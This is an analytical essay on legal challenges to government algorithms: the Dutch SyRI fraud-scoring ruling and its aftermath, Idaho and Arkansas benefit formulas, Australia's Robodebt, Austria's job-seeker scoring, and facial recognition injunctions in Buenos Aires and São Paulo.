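The ministry received the Capelle evaluation in March 2018 but did not publish it until June 2019, a delay that Van Ark blamed partly on staff changes. She later told the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of parliament, that the draft and final versions gave different numbers of investigations resulting from SyRI, and that she could not find out why. As far as she could establish, SyRI had led to none. The Inlichtingenbureau had also kept source files from Capelle and Eindhoven for almost a year and a half after it should have destroyed them.

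It is unclear how much fraud the other four projects found. In April 2020, Van Ark herself concluded that SyRI had not proved to be an efficient and effective tool.

### Who could sue

The court accepted four organisations as claimants: the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, the civil rights group Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, Privacy First and an association of psychotherapy practices. The trade union federation FNV joined on their side. The court rejected a council representing people on benefits as a claimant, because it was not a legal person, and two writers, because they could not show that SyRI had any concrete connection with their own lives.

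Few people could have met that last requirement, since the government did not tell residents individually that it had processed their data. This secrecy, which the claimants were challenging, made it hard for any individual to sue. Dutch law allows organisations to sue on behalf of a general interest, and without that rule the court might have declared the case inadmissible.

### The privacy test

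Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A government may interfere with it only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for a legitimate aim, such as the country's economic wellbeing. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. The Hague District Court found that the law behind SyRI failed the necessity test, so it did not decide whether that law was clear enough to count as a proper legal basis.

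The court accepted part of the government's argument, agreeing that there was a pressing need to fight fraud. It cited undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants objected that SyRI's projects had produced nothing. The court replied that the State did not have to establish in advance that the tool worked, which was generous given what the ministry already knew about Capelle.

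The law failed the proportionality test, which requires a fair balance between the public benefit and the intrusion. The court held that a government using new technology has a special responsibility to get this balance right. It took the idea from *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom*, a 2008 European Court of Human Rights case about police storage of fingerprints and DNA.

The main fault was secrecy. The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning, while the State described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing records. The court could not tell who was right, because the State had withheld the model from the judges too. The court assumed from ministers' statements that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the law would have allowed it. The judges also could not see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report without knowing what had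 caused it.

The State argued that people would change their behaviour if they knew the indicators. This argument has some force against publishing the model, since anyone who knows that lock-up garages attract attention can rent them in a relative's name, but it does not apply to showing the model to an independent inspector. The court left room for such a compromise, since it objected that the law provided neither insight into the model nor "further legal safeguards to compensate" for the lack of it.

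The court also criticised how the agencies decided what data to use. Each agency judged only whether its own files were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined data before the files were linked. The steering group that advised the minister had no binding vote, and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The State had assessed the privacy risks of the law as a whole before the GDPR applied, but not those of each project.

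### Discrimination and automated decisions

The claimants argued that SyRI stigmatised poor neighbourhoods. If agencies search only in certain districts, they will find more violations there than elsewhere, which seems to justify searching there again. The UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty supported them.

The court agreed that SyRI might link people to fraud because of low income or an immigrant background. It could not determine whether the State had dealt with this risk, because the State kept the model secret. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and it said that using the system only in problem districts was not necessarily unlawful.

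The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The judges found that a SyRI risk report had a significant effect on private life, even if no investigation followed. They did not rule on whether it counted as an automated decision, because they had already found a breach of Article 8. The judgment therefore leaves open whether a scoring system with a published model and an independent check would comply with the GDPR.

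### What the court ordered

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Deprive the legal provisions of effect | Granted for Section 65 of the SUWI Act, the law on how benefit agencies are organised, and for Chapter 5a of its decree; refused for Section 64 |
| Forbid the State to process data through SyRI | Not assessed, because the court linked the request to the two writers it had turned away |
| Disclose the models used in Eindhoven and Capelle | Refused, because the claimants could use a separate administrative procedure |
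| Destroy all data collected for SyRI | Refused as too general |
| Declare that the tax administration had broken its duty of confidentiality | Refused, partly for lack of evidence |

Section 65 and Chapter 5a were the rules specific to SyRI. Section 64 lets agencies share data to fight fraud, and the court found nothing wrong with it on its own. The ruling formally covered only the four organisations and the people whose interests they represent, but this hardly limited it because Privacy First represents all citizens of the Netherlands. The ruling took effect at once and would have stayed in force during an appeal.

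The court held its hearing on 29 October 2019, nearly ten months after ordering the parties to appear. The judges ruled 99 days later, when SyRI had had its own legal basis for just over six years.

Privacy First credits the lawsuit with persuading several municipalities, including Rotterdam, to stop using SyRI in 2019, before the court ruled. The judgment removed SyRI's legal basis, but when Van Ark responded to it, no SyRI projects were running and the ministry had received no new requests for some time.

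An interim order in 2018 might have stopped more than the ruling did, because the government announced the Haarlem project and the second Rotterdam project that year. But the claimants would have needed to show a probable breach before the ministry had published the Capelle evaluation and while it was refusing to disclose the model.

### The Dutch aftermath

The government did not appeal. Van Ark announced the decision in a letter to parliament on 23 April 2020 and gave SyRI's poor results as one reason (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2020). The ministry would refuse any new request to use the system. Van Ark also wanted to develop a new instrument with better privacy safeguards, and said the joint fraud teams should continue their work.

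The old rules set a two-year limit on the existing risk reports. The ministry had destroyed the Capelle reports before the end of 2018. Reports from the last two projects would have expired under the same limit even without a court order, though it is unclear whether any agency used them after the judgment.

Minutes of the fraud teams' steering group, released by the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid (2022), show that in June 2020 the group ended a project to develop SyRI further. At the same meeting it gave several neighbourhood and address projects another six months because the pandemic had delayed them. By December the ministry had interviewed SyRI's former users. All of them saw value in a new risk tool, and some wanted to restart SyRI.

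But the ruling had made officials more cautious. In 2018 the steering group had developed a map that used its members' data to show fraud risks by neighbourhood. In late 2020 the map was out of use, and ministers were reluctant to take concrete steps to bring it back. The minutes of the December meeting record a wish to prevent a repeat of what happened with SyRI.

The joint projects that continued worked differently. Pro Facto's *Privacy en non-discriminatie bij samenwerking in de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024), a study for the ministry, examined four projects from 2020 to 2023 in detail. Each agency searched its own records for suspicious addresses and entered them in a shared system. The project's leaders then picked addresses that two or more agencies had entered, or that seemed relevant to more than one. Inspectors from the agencies met to decide what to do about these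 addresses.

This procedure is less intrusive than SyRI because nobody merges the records of a whole neighbourhood and scores them centrally. But it repeats some of the faults the court criticised. Pro Facto found that agencies could not see how their partners selected data, and that nobody monitored whether the criteria singled out particular groups without good reason. An agency could also create risk indicators for a specific project.

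The neighbourhood projects had stopped by November 2024, almost five years after the judgment, though no court had ordered this. In *Onderzoeken uitgevoerd ten behoeve van de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams*, Van Hijum (2024), then minister of social affairs, told parliament that none were running and that the steering group would start no new ones while it was still working on Pro Facto's recommendations. It is unclear whether any have started since.

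Some municipalities had their own scoring tools. According to FNV, several kept using a "fraud scorecard" for people on benefits after the ruling. The union cites journalists' findings that a person's occupation or neighbourhood could raise their score sharply. FNV is not a neutral source, since it was a party to the SyRI case. The scorecard did not depend on Section 65, so the judgment did not automatically end it.

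Bagchi (2025) notes in *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, a study of the ten largest Dutch municipalities, that municipalities' use of algorithms has kept growing. The study covers algorithms of every kind, so it does not show that fraud scoring has grown too.

### The data-sharing law

The government submitted a bill on data-sharing partnerships to parliament on 24 April 2020, the day after it announced that it would not appeal. Critics saw the bill as a successor to SyRI. A month later, the coalition behind the lawsuit wrote to the cabinet about the bill in Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), reminding ministers that they had accepted a judgment against a system with too few limits and no effective safeguards against abuse.

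FNV and the council of benefit claimants feared that the new law would lead to another disaster like the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The privacy regulator opposed several drafts, according to the IT news site Computable. Parliament passed an amended version in June 2024, and it took effect on 1 March 2025.

The comparison with SyRI is only partly fair. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), the law covers four existing partnerships, which deal with organised crime, money laundering, criminal assets and people with complex care and safety problems. The welfare fraud teams are not among them and still rely on Section 64. Computable reports that people receive a notice when the partners exchange their data, which SyRI's rules did not require.

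The critics are more persuasive about what the law could become, because the government can add other partnerships to it later. If it adds the welfare fraud teams, the law will look much more like a successor to SyRI. Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2023) sets out a separate bill meant to guarantee parliament a role in such additions.

### An ended practice or one lost legal basis

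The judgment is narrower than Privacy First's account, which says the court decided that the government must immediately stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis. The judges did not find that risk profiles in themselves breach Article 8, and they encouraged the government to use new technology against fraud. An agency could lawfully continue scoring people if it had another legal basis and better safeguards.

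The ruling had effects beyond one section of a law. Digital Freedom Fund, which supports digital rights lawsuits, reports in *The SyRI Victory* that UWV began to review its internal fraud systems in response and that many municipal councils questioned local ones. It also says the tax administration shut down a fraud detection system, but this followed an investigation by the privacy regulator, so the court deserves little of the credit.

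The ruling probably did more to stop SyRI from expanding than to help people it was already harming. In Capelle, its risk reports had led to no investigations. But the State was developing new models for companies and addresses, and it eventually wanted to design models for individual projects. Without the judgment, officials could have fixed the faulty data fields and offered a working version to every municipality. Instead, the ministry spent part of 2020 asking SyRI's former users what they wanted from a replacement.

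On the day of the judgment, the UN rapporteur Philip Alston called it a strong precedent for other courts, in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). Its reasoning is relevant in other countries because Article 8 applies in every country that has joined the European Convention, and many governments keep their risk models secret for the same reason as the Dutch. But a district court made the ruling, and no higher Dutch court reviewed it because the State did not appeal. Judges elsewhere may find the argument persuasive, as may lawyers challenging benefit algorithms in other countries, but those judges do not have to follow it.

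## Court orders against benefit and debt algorithms

Judges in two US states stopped automated benefit cuts within 16 days of a lawsuit, while the Dutch claimants waited 680 days for a ruling on SyRI. The Idaho order restored disability budgets that the state had cut with a formula, and the Arkansas order protected seven people from losing hours of home care. With no such order in Australia, the government demanded repayments under the Robodebt scheme for more than four years and gave it up only when a test case was about to reach court. Austria's privacy regulator banned a system for scoring job-seekers before its national launch, but a court overturned the ban four months later.

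| System | Time in use | Response time | People | What the order covered | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho's budget tool | 7 months in its disputed version | 16 days from the lawsuit | About 3,300 in the programme | Twelve claimants, later the whole programme | None by January 2026 |
| Arkansas's care-hours algorithm | About a year | 12 days from the lawsuit | About 8,800 in the programme | Seven claimants, later the whole programme | New assessment under a new rule |
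| Robodebt, Australia | More than four years | No halt order | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | One woman's debt | No more debts based on averaging alone |
| Austria's job-seeker scores | Trials only | Unclear | All registered job-seekers, if launched | The whole system, from January 2021 | None known |

### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities through Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people who are poor or disabled. Once a year an assessor visits each person and fills in a form about their needs, and software turns the answers into a budget. It starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts dollars for each answer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the example of a claimant, K.C., whose fixed sum was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her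 age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before the rest of the answers were counted. The final figure limited how much care she could buy that year.

The state had used versions of this tool for several years when it changed the weights in July 2011. According to the federal appeals ruling in the case, the Ninth Circuit's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the tool's constant had been $54,965.65 until then. Part of the drop in the constant was an accounting change, because the tool now counted living situation separately, but it also stopped counting whether a person needed help to move around. Many budgets fell that autumn. The claimants' complaint, published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), put the largest cut at 42 percent.

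The letters announcing the new budgets contained a dollar figure but no reason for the change. Officials called the formula a trade secret, according to the *K.W. v. Armstrong* page of the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the claimants.

Twelve people sued on 18 January 2012. On 3 February Judge Lynn Winmill issued a temporary restraining order that restored their services. In March the state agreed to a preliminary injunction that kept those services at their earlier level until the court approved a better letter. The court rejected the state's drafts of the letter in 2012, 2014 and 2016. It did not extend the injunction to the rest of the programme until March 2014. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* puts the value of the restored care at about $30 million a year.

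The injunction also required the state to let the claimants copy the documents behind the formula, which shifted the case from the letters to the tool itself. The state had started with records for 3,512 people but used only 733 of them to build the tool. Many of the others had unmatched identity numbers, missing assessments or absurd amounts, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The court put the share of discarded records at 66 percent, but its own figures give 79 percent.

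The department's staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of people too little. Before the state abolished reviews of contested budgets, employees raised 62 percent of the budgets they reviewed. People who got too little were presumably the most likely to ask for a review, so this doesn't mean that most budgets were wrong. Officials had also planned to test the tool regularly, but they stopped on legal advice because of the lawsuit. The lawsuit therefore contributed to the tool's faults going unrepaired for four years.

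Appeals did little to make up for the lack of testing. A manager could raise a budget for reasons of "health and safety", but no one had defined the term in writing, and hearing officers could not change budgets. Nearly 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them. People disputing an assessor's scores could not use the scoring booklet at the hearing because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential.

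On 28 March 2016, Judge Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. He did not forbid the state to use it, but gave the state 90 days to submit plans for improving and testing it, defining "health and safety", making the booklet available, and finding each person a competent helper for appeals.

### Ten years without a replacement

The two sides settled, and in January 2017 the court approved a deal under which Idaho would build a new tool, ideally within about two years. A working group that included the claimants' lawyers reviewed an assessment called the SIS-A, and the state then chose it. Apparently nobody had asked whether participants could read the user's manual, which the publisher refused to share. According to the ACLU of Idaho, a magistrate judge ruled in 2023 that hiding the manual from people throughout the budget process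 "defies logic". The publisher then stopped working with Idaho.

By then the state had already missed a June 2022 court deadline. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the department in contempt, mainly because it had delayed the new tool without asking for more time. As a mild penalty, Winmill ordered the department to pay the claimants' lawyers for one year of monitoring. After 13 years on the case, Winmill wrote that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

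The court had also appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the parties choose a tool and reports to the judge. In September 2025 the department was still inviting people to online sessions about the selection process, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), a status note from January 2026, says the department had gone "back to square one".

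### Arkansas's home-care hours

Arkansas's ARChoices programme pays for helpers who dress and bathe people at home if they are disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In 2016 the state replaced their judgment with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment. Seven people who later sued said the switch had cut their hours by 43 percent on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

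The Arkansas Department of Human Services dates the seven plaintiffs' lawsuit to 26 January 2017 and the temporary restraining order to 7 February. The order barred the department from reassessing the plaintiffs and reducing their hours under the new system. The department appealed, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order that November in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

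The restraining order did not cover the other participants in the programme, and the state kept using the algorithm for them for another 15 months, until Judge Wendell Griffen ruled on 14 May 2018. Griffen agreed with the claimants' lawyers that the department had not given adequate notice of the change, and barred the algorithm until the department had properly adopted a rule for it.

The department tried to get around this by obtaining an emergency rule through the legislature. On 21 May, Griffen again ordered it to stop using the algorithm and told its lawyers to explain why it was not in contempt (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Judge*, 2018). He later found the department in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned the finding. In a dissent quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote that the department "appears to have circumvented" the May order.

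While its appeal against the injunction was pending, the department adopted a new rule. Griffen's court found that the department had followed the proper procedure this time and dissolved the injunction. The Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) because there was no longer anything to decide. From 2019 the state used a different assessment, with standard times for each task a helper performs.

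### Why the courts asked for reasons

Both judges could stop the cuts without deciding how many hours or dollars any claimant needed. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars states from taking a person's property without due process of law, and since *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970 the Supreme Court has treated benefits that people already receive as property. Due process generally requires notice and a fair chance to object.

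The Ninth Circuit reasoned that Idaho law entitled participants to services up to the value of their calculated budget. Officials would not approve a care plan that cost more than the budget, so a lower budget took away part of that entitlement. The court concluded that the state therefore owed people an explanation detailed enough for them to prepare a defence, and that a letter with only a dollar figure could not provide one.

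The state objected that each budget lasted only a year, so nobody could count on keeping it. The judges replied that the yearly review was a procedure for changing the benefit and did not limit the right to it. The state also argued that people could recover the money on appeal. That argument is weak because someone who doesn't know why their budget fell can hardly know what to appeal.

Evidence of error still matters because under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, judges decide how much procedure the state owes by weighing the importance of the benefit, the risk of a mistaken decision and the cost of extra safeguards. Idaho's poor data and the inadequate budgets made the risk of mistakes look high, which strengthened the case for better appeals. The claimants could rely on the error rate without recalculating every person's budget.

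A missing explanation is also much easier to prove quickly than a faulty formula. A judge can see the omission by reading the letter, whereas the evidence for a faulty formula is usually in the agency's files and needs an expert to interpret it. In Idaho, the two sides' experts still disagreed in 2016 about how to repair the tool. A claimant who needs an order within two weeks has to rely on a fault that the judge can see immediately. If the agency sends everyone the same letter, one ruling can cover every recipient.

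Rule-making law also lets a court stop an algorithm without deciding how often it is wrong. Agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before they adopt it, so a court can compare what the agency published with what it then did. Griffen could stop the Arkansas algorithm on this basis, although it did make errors. The Verge reported in 2018 that the software had miscalculated hours for hundreds of people because it handled cerebral palsy wrongly.

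### How averaging created false debts

The main fault in Australia's Robodebt system was its arithmetic. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income over longer periods. The software spread this income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the second half. In this simplified scheme, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

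| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit | No claim | A$500 |
| Benefit according to averaging | No claim | A$50 |

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing. Averaging moves half of her wages into the months when she had none, so she seems to have been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850. A 10 percent penalty would add A$585. The method gave the right result for people who earned the same wage every fortnight and worked worst for casual workers and people who moved in and out of jobs, who are also among the most likely to need benefits.

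The government then left it to the person to explain the difference. If she did not supply enough information, officials treated the debt as real and could take it from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

The Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

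### The Amato case and the years before it

Victoria Legal Aid brought Deanna Amato's case to test the whole method. The case shows how little a person might know about a debt. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the government claimed A$2,754 from her, sent its letters to an old address, added a penalty when she did not answer and seized her tax refund. In an earlier test case, the government wiped Madeleine Masterton's debt before a judge could rule on averaging.

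The government conceded a week before Amato's hearing. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. According to The Canberra Times, the orders recorded that the decision-maker "could not have been satisfied" that Amato owed the alleged amount. She had already received her refund and now received A$92 in interest.

The orders covered only her debt. The government had announced a week earlier that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone (Information Age, 2019). The change to Robodebt was therefore not strictly a legal halt, though the approaching hearing most likely explains its timing.

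The government's own lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected the method many times, but each decision settled only one person's debt, so officials could lose a case and keep using the method on everyone else. This served the government better than defending the method in court, where a judge might have ruled against it for good.

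In 2020 the government announced refunds of about A$721 million. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, and the government promised not to pursue certain people for invalid debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. A law firm had filed the class action in November 2019, the same month as the Amato orders.

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry the government set up in August 2022, uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen when they settled. The commission reported in July 2023 that the proposal sent to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that income assessments would not change. Lawyers used the documents to argue that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, a claim the first settlement had not covered.

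On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach approved a second Robodebt settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation. People who had repaid money can take A$1,750 without proving any loss, or apply for more if they can show harm such as psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers some relatives and partners of people whose deaths were connected with a Robodebt. The court expects the last individual payments by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

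### Austria's ban before launch

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a statistical model that used age, sex, education, past jobs and other details to predict each job-seeker's chances of finding work. The model sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances, and the AMS planned to concentrate costly training on the middle group, where it expected the money to help most. Being a woman lowered a person's score. The AMS argued that the model only reflected the real labour market, but giving a woman less help because employers discriminate against her disadvantages her a second time.

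In August 2020 the privacy regulator banned the system as of 1 January 2021 unless the AMS had a proper legal basis by then. The AMS had only run trials, so the regulator had stepped in before most people could be affected, which is rare. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban on 18 December, but the AMS still held back the national launch while the regulator appealed.

Three years later, on 21 December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set aside the ruling in favour of the AMS. It held that a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if it largely determines what a counsellor does, even if a human formally makes the decision. The Hague court had left much the same question open in the SyRI case. The Austrian judges sent the case back to the lower court to examine how counsellors would use the scores in practice. It is unclear how that court ruled.

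### What restored benefits can protect

An injunction that restores the previous benefit can help people far more directly than a fine or a declaration. In Idaho, an injunction has protected participants since 2012, even though the state has failed to do what the court asked. While the state looks for a new tool, participants keep at least the highest budget they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

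But the Idaho order did not compensate anyone for care they had already lost. Under the Eleventh Amendment, federal courts generally cannot make a state compensate people for past losses, so each month without an injunction adds to the losses that these courts cannot repair. A disabled person who goes without help for half a year cannot use those hours later. People who join the programme now have no old budget to return to, and a guaranteed sum buys less care as helpers' wages rise, unless the state increases it.

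A state can also save money in ways the order does not mention. The Idaho status note describes an option to lower Medicaid's payment rates for home care companies. Together with an earlier cut, this would reduce the rates by 10 percent. Participants would keep their budgets but might have trouble finding a company willing to provide their care.

In Arkansas in 2017, a quick court order let seven claimants keep their hours, while thousands of others remained under the same algorithm with the same legal fault. The case shows that who sues can matter as much as what the judge decides. Unless a court soon extends such an order to everyone affected, most of the harm continues.

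Many Robodebt victims needed an early freeze on debt collection and then a refund, rather than a restored benefit, because the government had made them repay benefits from years before. If a court had frozen collection in 2017, the government could still have used payslips or bank records to pursue any genuine debts later.

### Whether agencies return with the same policy

Within days of losing in court, the Arkansas department tried to keep its algorithm through an emergency rule. The injunction ended once the department had properly adopted a rule, which makes Arkansas the best evidence for the common claim that a procedural win only teaches an agency to follow procedure. But the new rule used a different assessment instead of restoring the old formula. The lawsuit gave recipients time and opened the policy to public comment, but it did not guarantee anyone a particular number of care hours.

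In Idaho, by contrast, the requirement to give reasons was if anything harder to meet than a ban on one formula, which the state could have satisfied by switching to another secret one. The claimants first asked why their budgets had fallen, and the documents they obtained helped them prove that the tool was unreliable. Procedural requirements then blocked the replacement tool too, because the state could not use an assessment whose manual people were not allowed to read.

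A ruling on the substance is safer when the fault is as clear as Robodebt's, because a better letter could not have made averaged income a lawful basis for a debt. But that argument took more than four years to make the government concede, while the procedural arguments in Idaho and Arkansas produced orders in about two weeks. Claimants who can make both arguments have good reason to use the procedural one to stop the cuts and to keep investigating the formula while the order is in force.

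## Orders against facial recognition

Judges and regulators have ordered police forces, a metro, shops, employers and an airport to stop using facial recognition, usually with some effect. They have had much less success with Clearview AI, an American company that collects photos of faces from the internet and lets police search them. It kept its database running while regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands ordered it to delete people's data.

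### How a camera picks out a face

In live facial recognition, software finds each face in a camera image and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It compares the template with those of people on a watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score passes a threshold set by the operator, the software raises an alarm, and a person decides what to do next. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms, but the system misses more people on the watchlist.

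Even a low error rate produces many false alarms in a large crowd. Mendonça (2024), a study of the São Paulo metro's plans for facial recognition, cites the metro's figure of 4 million passengers a day. In a test on passport photos, the metro's software wrongly matched about 0.1 percent of faces and missed 0.91 percent of those it should have matched. The table below assumes that the metro scans every passenger once a day and that 400 of them are on a watchlist. Its right-hand column uses invented error rates for a higher threshold.

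| | Error rates from the test | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent passengers wrongly matched | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Wanted passengers missed | 0.91% | 10% |
| False alarms a day | About 4,000 | About 400 |
| Correct alarms a day | 396 | 360 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 9% | 47% |

At the tested error rates, guards would stop ten innocent people for every wanted one. Real results could be worse, because passengers don't pose for metro cameras as they do for passport photos, and a longer watchlist gives each face more chances to match the wrong person. But the metro planned to connect only about 600 of its 5,000 new cameras to the face-matching software, so it would not have scanned everyone.

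### Buenos Aires

On 25 April 2019, Buenos Aires started using street cameras to look for fugitives. *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026) reports that the city promised at the launch to search for nobody else. The watchlist came from CONARC, a national register of people wanted by the courts, and the photos from the national identity registry.

Police soon detained the wrong people. Brodersen's *Reconocimiento facial* (2025) describes how Guillermo Ibarrola spent almost a week in custody in 2019 because officers confused him with a fugitive of the same name. The mistake seems to have been in the register, so a better threshold would probably not have helped him. According to Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023), the groups that sued the city counted 141 people with no warrant among 1,648 detained, or about 9 percent. The city blamed errors in CONARC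 and said there had been no false positives since it adjusted the system in September 2019.

The digital rights group ODIA sued in 2020 and asked for an interim suspension. Judge Roberto Gallardo spent more than a year on procedure and evidence before deciding. According to his order, the Juzgado de 1ra Instancia en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 2's *Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino O.D.I.A. sobre otros procesos incidentales* (2022), the identity registry's records changed the case. They showed that the city's security ministry had extracted biometric data 9,392,372 times, although CONARC listed only about 40,000 people. The claimants found politicians, athletes and one of their own lawyers among the names.

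Gallardo suspended the system on 11 April 2022. He kept the order secret until the next day, when he sent federal airport police to the city's monitoring centre and the ministry to copy the data before anyone could delete it. Ordinary security cameras stayed on.

The order may not have switched anything off. The security minister had said that the system had been off since April 2020 because of the pandemic. Gallardo doubted this because the city had repealed the formal decision to suspend the system and the ministry had extracted so much data. But he told residents that the order would not make them less safe, since the system was apparently already inactive. At the least, the order prevented the city from restarting the system and preserved the evidence.

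In July 2022 the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case and upheld the city's challenge to his suspension of the system, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). But the case continued under another judge, Elena Liberatori, who ruled on 7 September that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally. Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* notes that Liberatori treated privacy as a right people hold collectively, which few courts have done.

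An appeal court upheld the ruling on 28 April 2023. CELS, a human rights group that had joined the lawsuit, says in *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the* (2023) that the city had used the system to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. The city may not restart it until it has working oversight bodies, has investigated whether the system affects some groups more than others, and has told the public how it operates.

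These conditions have proved much harder to meet than the ones OpenAI accepted in Italy. Brodersen reported that the system was still inactive at the end of December 2025, more than two and a half years after the appeal ruling. It is unclear whether the city has restarted it since.

The rulings halted one system for years but did not stop officials from buying others, and facial recognition has spread elsewhere in Argentina. Researchers interviewed by Brodersen counted six active projects in the country, up from four in 2021, with new ones under way in Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) reports that the city has also bought many more cameras and new facial recognition technology. Perfil's *La vigilancia de Javier Milei y Jorge Macri* (2026) describes a similar expansion by the city and the national government.

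### The São Paulo metro

Public defenders and civil society groups sued the São Paulo metro on 3 March 2022, before its face-matching system was running, and won an injunction 19 days later. The Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo (2022) barred the metro from using facial recognition but allowed it to keep installing the equipment. The judge, Cynthia Thomé, noted that the metro had not provided precise information on how it would use the system or store the data. But the metro had already invested heavily, and stopping the installation could have caused irreversible losses.

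This compromise kept the metro ready to switch the system on as soon as the injunction ended. On 12 April an appeal judge refused to lift the injunction immediately. The Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo (2022) reasoned that the metro lost nothing by waiting, because the system was not yet running.

The metro used the same fact to argue that there was no emergency. It also pointed out that the claimants had first gone to court for documents almost two years before they sued. On 10 October the appeal court lifted the injunction. *Prefeitura suspende contratação do Sistema Smart Sampa* (Palhares and Villela, 2023) explains that the judges saw no proof of urgency or of serious harm that would be hard to repair, and considered the alleged risks premature and inconclusive.

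São Paulo's governor inaugurated the system on one metro line on 21 November, six weeks after the ruling, according to Biometric Update's *Brazil deploys ISS facial recognition to secure São Paulo metro*. The injunction had lasted 202 days without interrupting any service, and it may not have delayed the launch much. Mendonça found that the full case was still waiting for expert evidence in 2024, long after the system had started operating.

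The appeal ruling leaves claimants in a difficult position, because they have no false alarms or misused data to show a court before launch, and by the time they have better evidence, some of the harm has already happened. The metro wrote its assessment of the privacy risks only after the lawsuit began. A court could reasonably have kept the system off until an independent expert had examined that assessment, since the metro could keep using its ordinary cameras.

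Another São Paulo case went better for the claimants, perhaps because the cameras were already in use, and only for advertising. ViaQuatro, the company that runs the metro's Line 4, had installed doors with screens that detected passengers' faces and their reactions to advertisements. A judge ordered the company to stop the detection while the case was pending, and to put stickers over the cameras so that anyone could see it had complied. ViaQuatro argued that the doors only detected faces, without identifying anyone.

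On 7 May 2021, the court still found a violation of privacy, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *IDEC vs. Via Quatro* (2022). ViaQuatro lost its appeal two years later, and the appeal court raised the penalty fivefold to 500,000 reais, as the consumer group Idec (2023) reports.

A much shorter injunction held up the tender for Smart Sampa, the city government's own plan for 20,000 cameras with facial recognition. A judge suspended the tender on a Thursday in May 2023 because the plan could threaten fundamental rights, including by reproducing racism. An appeal judge let it go ahead within days, and the city moved the bidding from the following Tuesday to that Friday, according to J1 Diário.

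### British rulings without a ban

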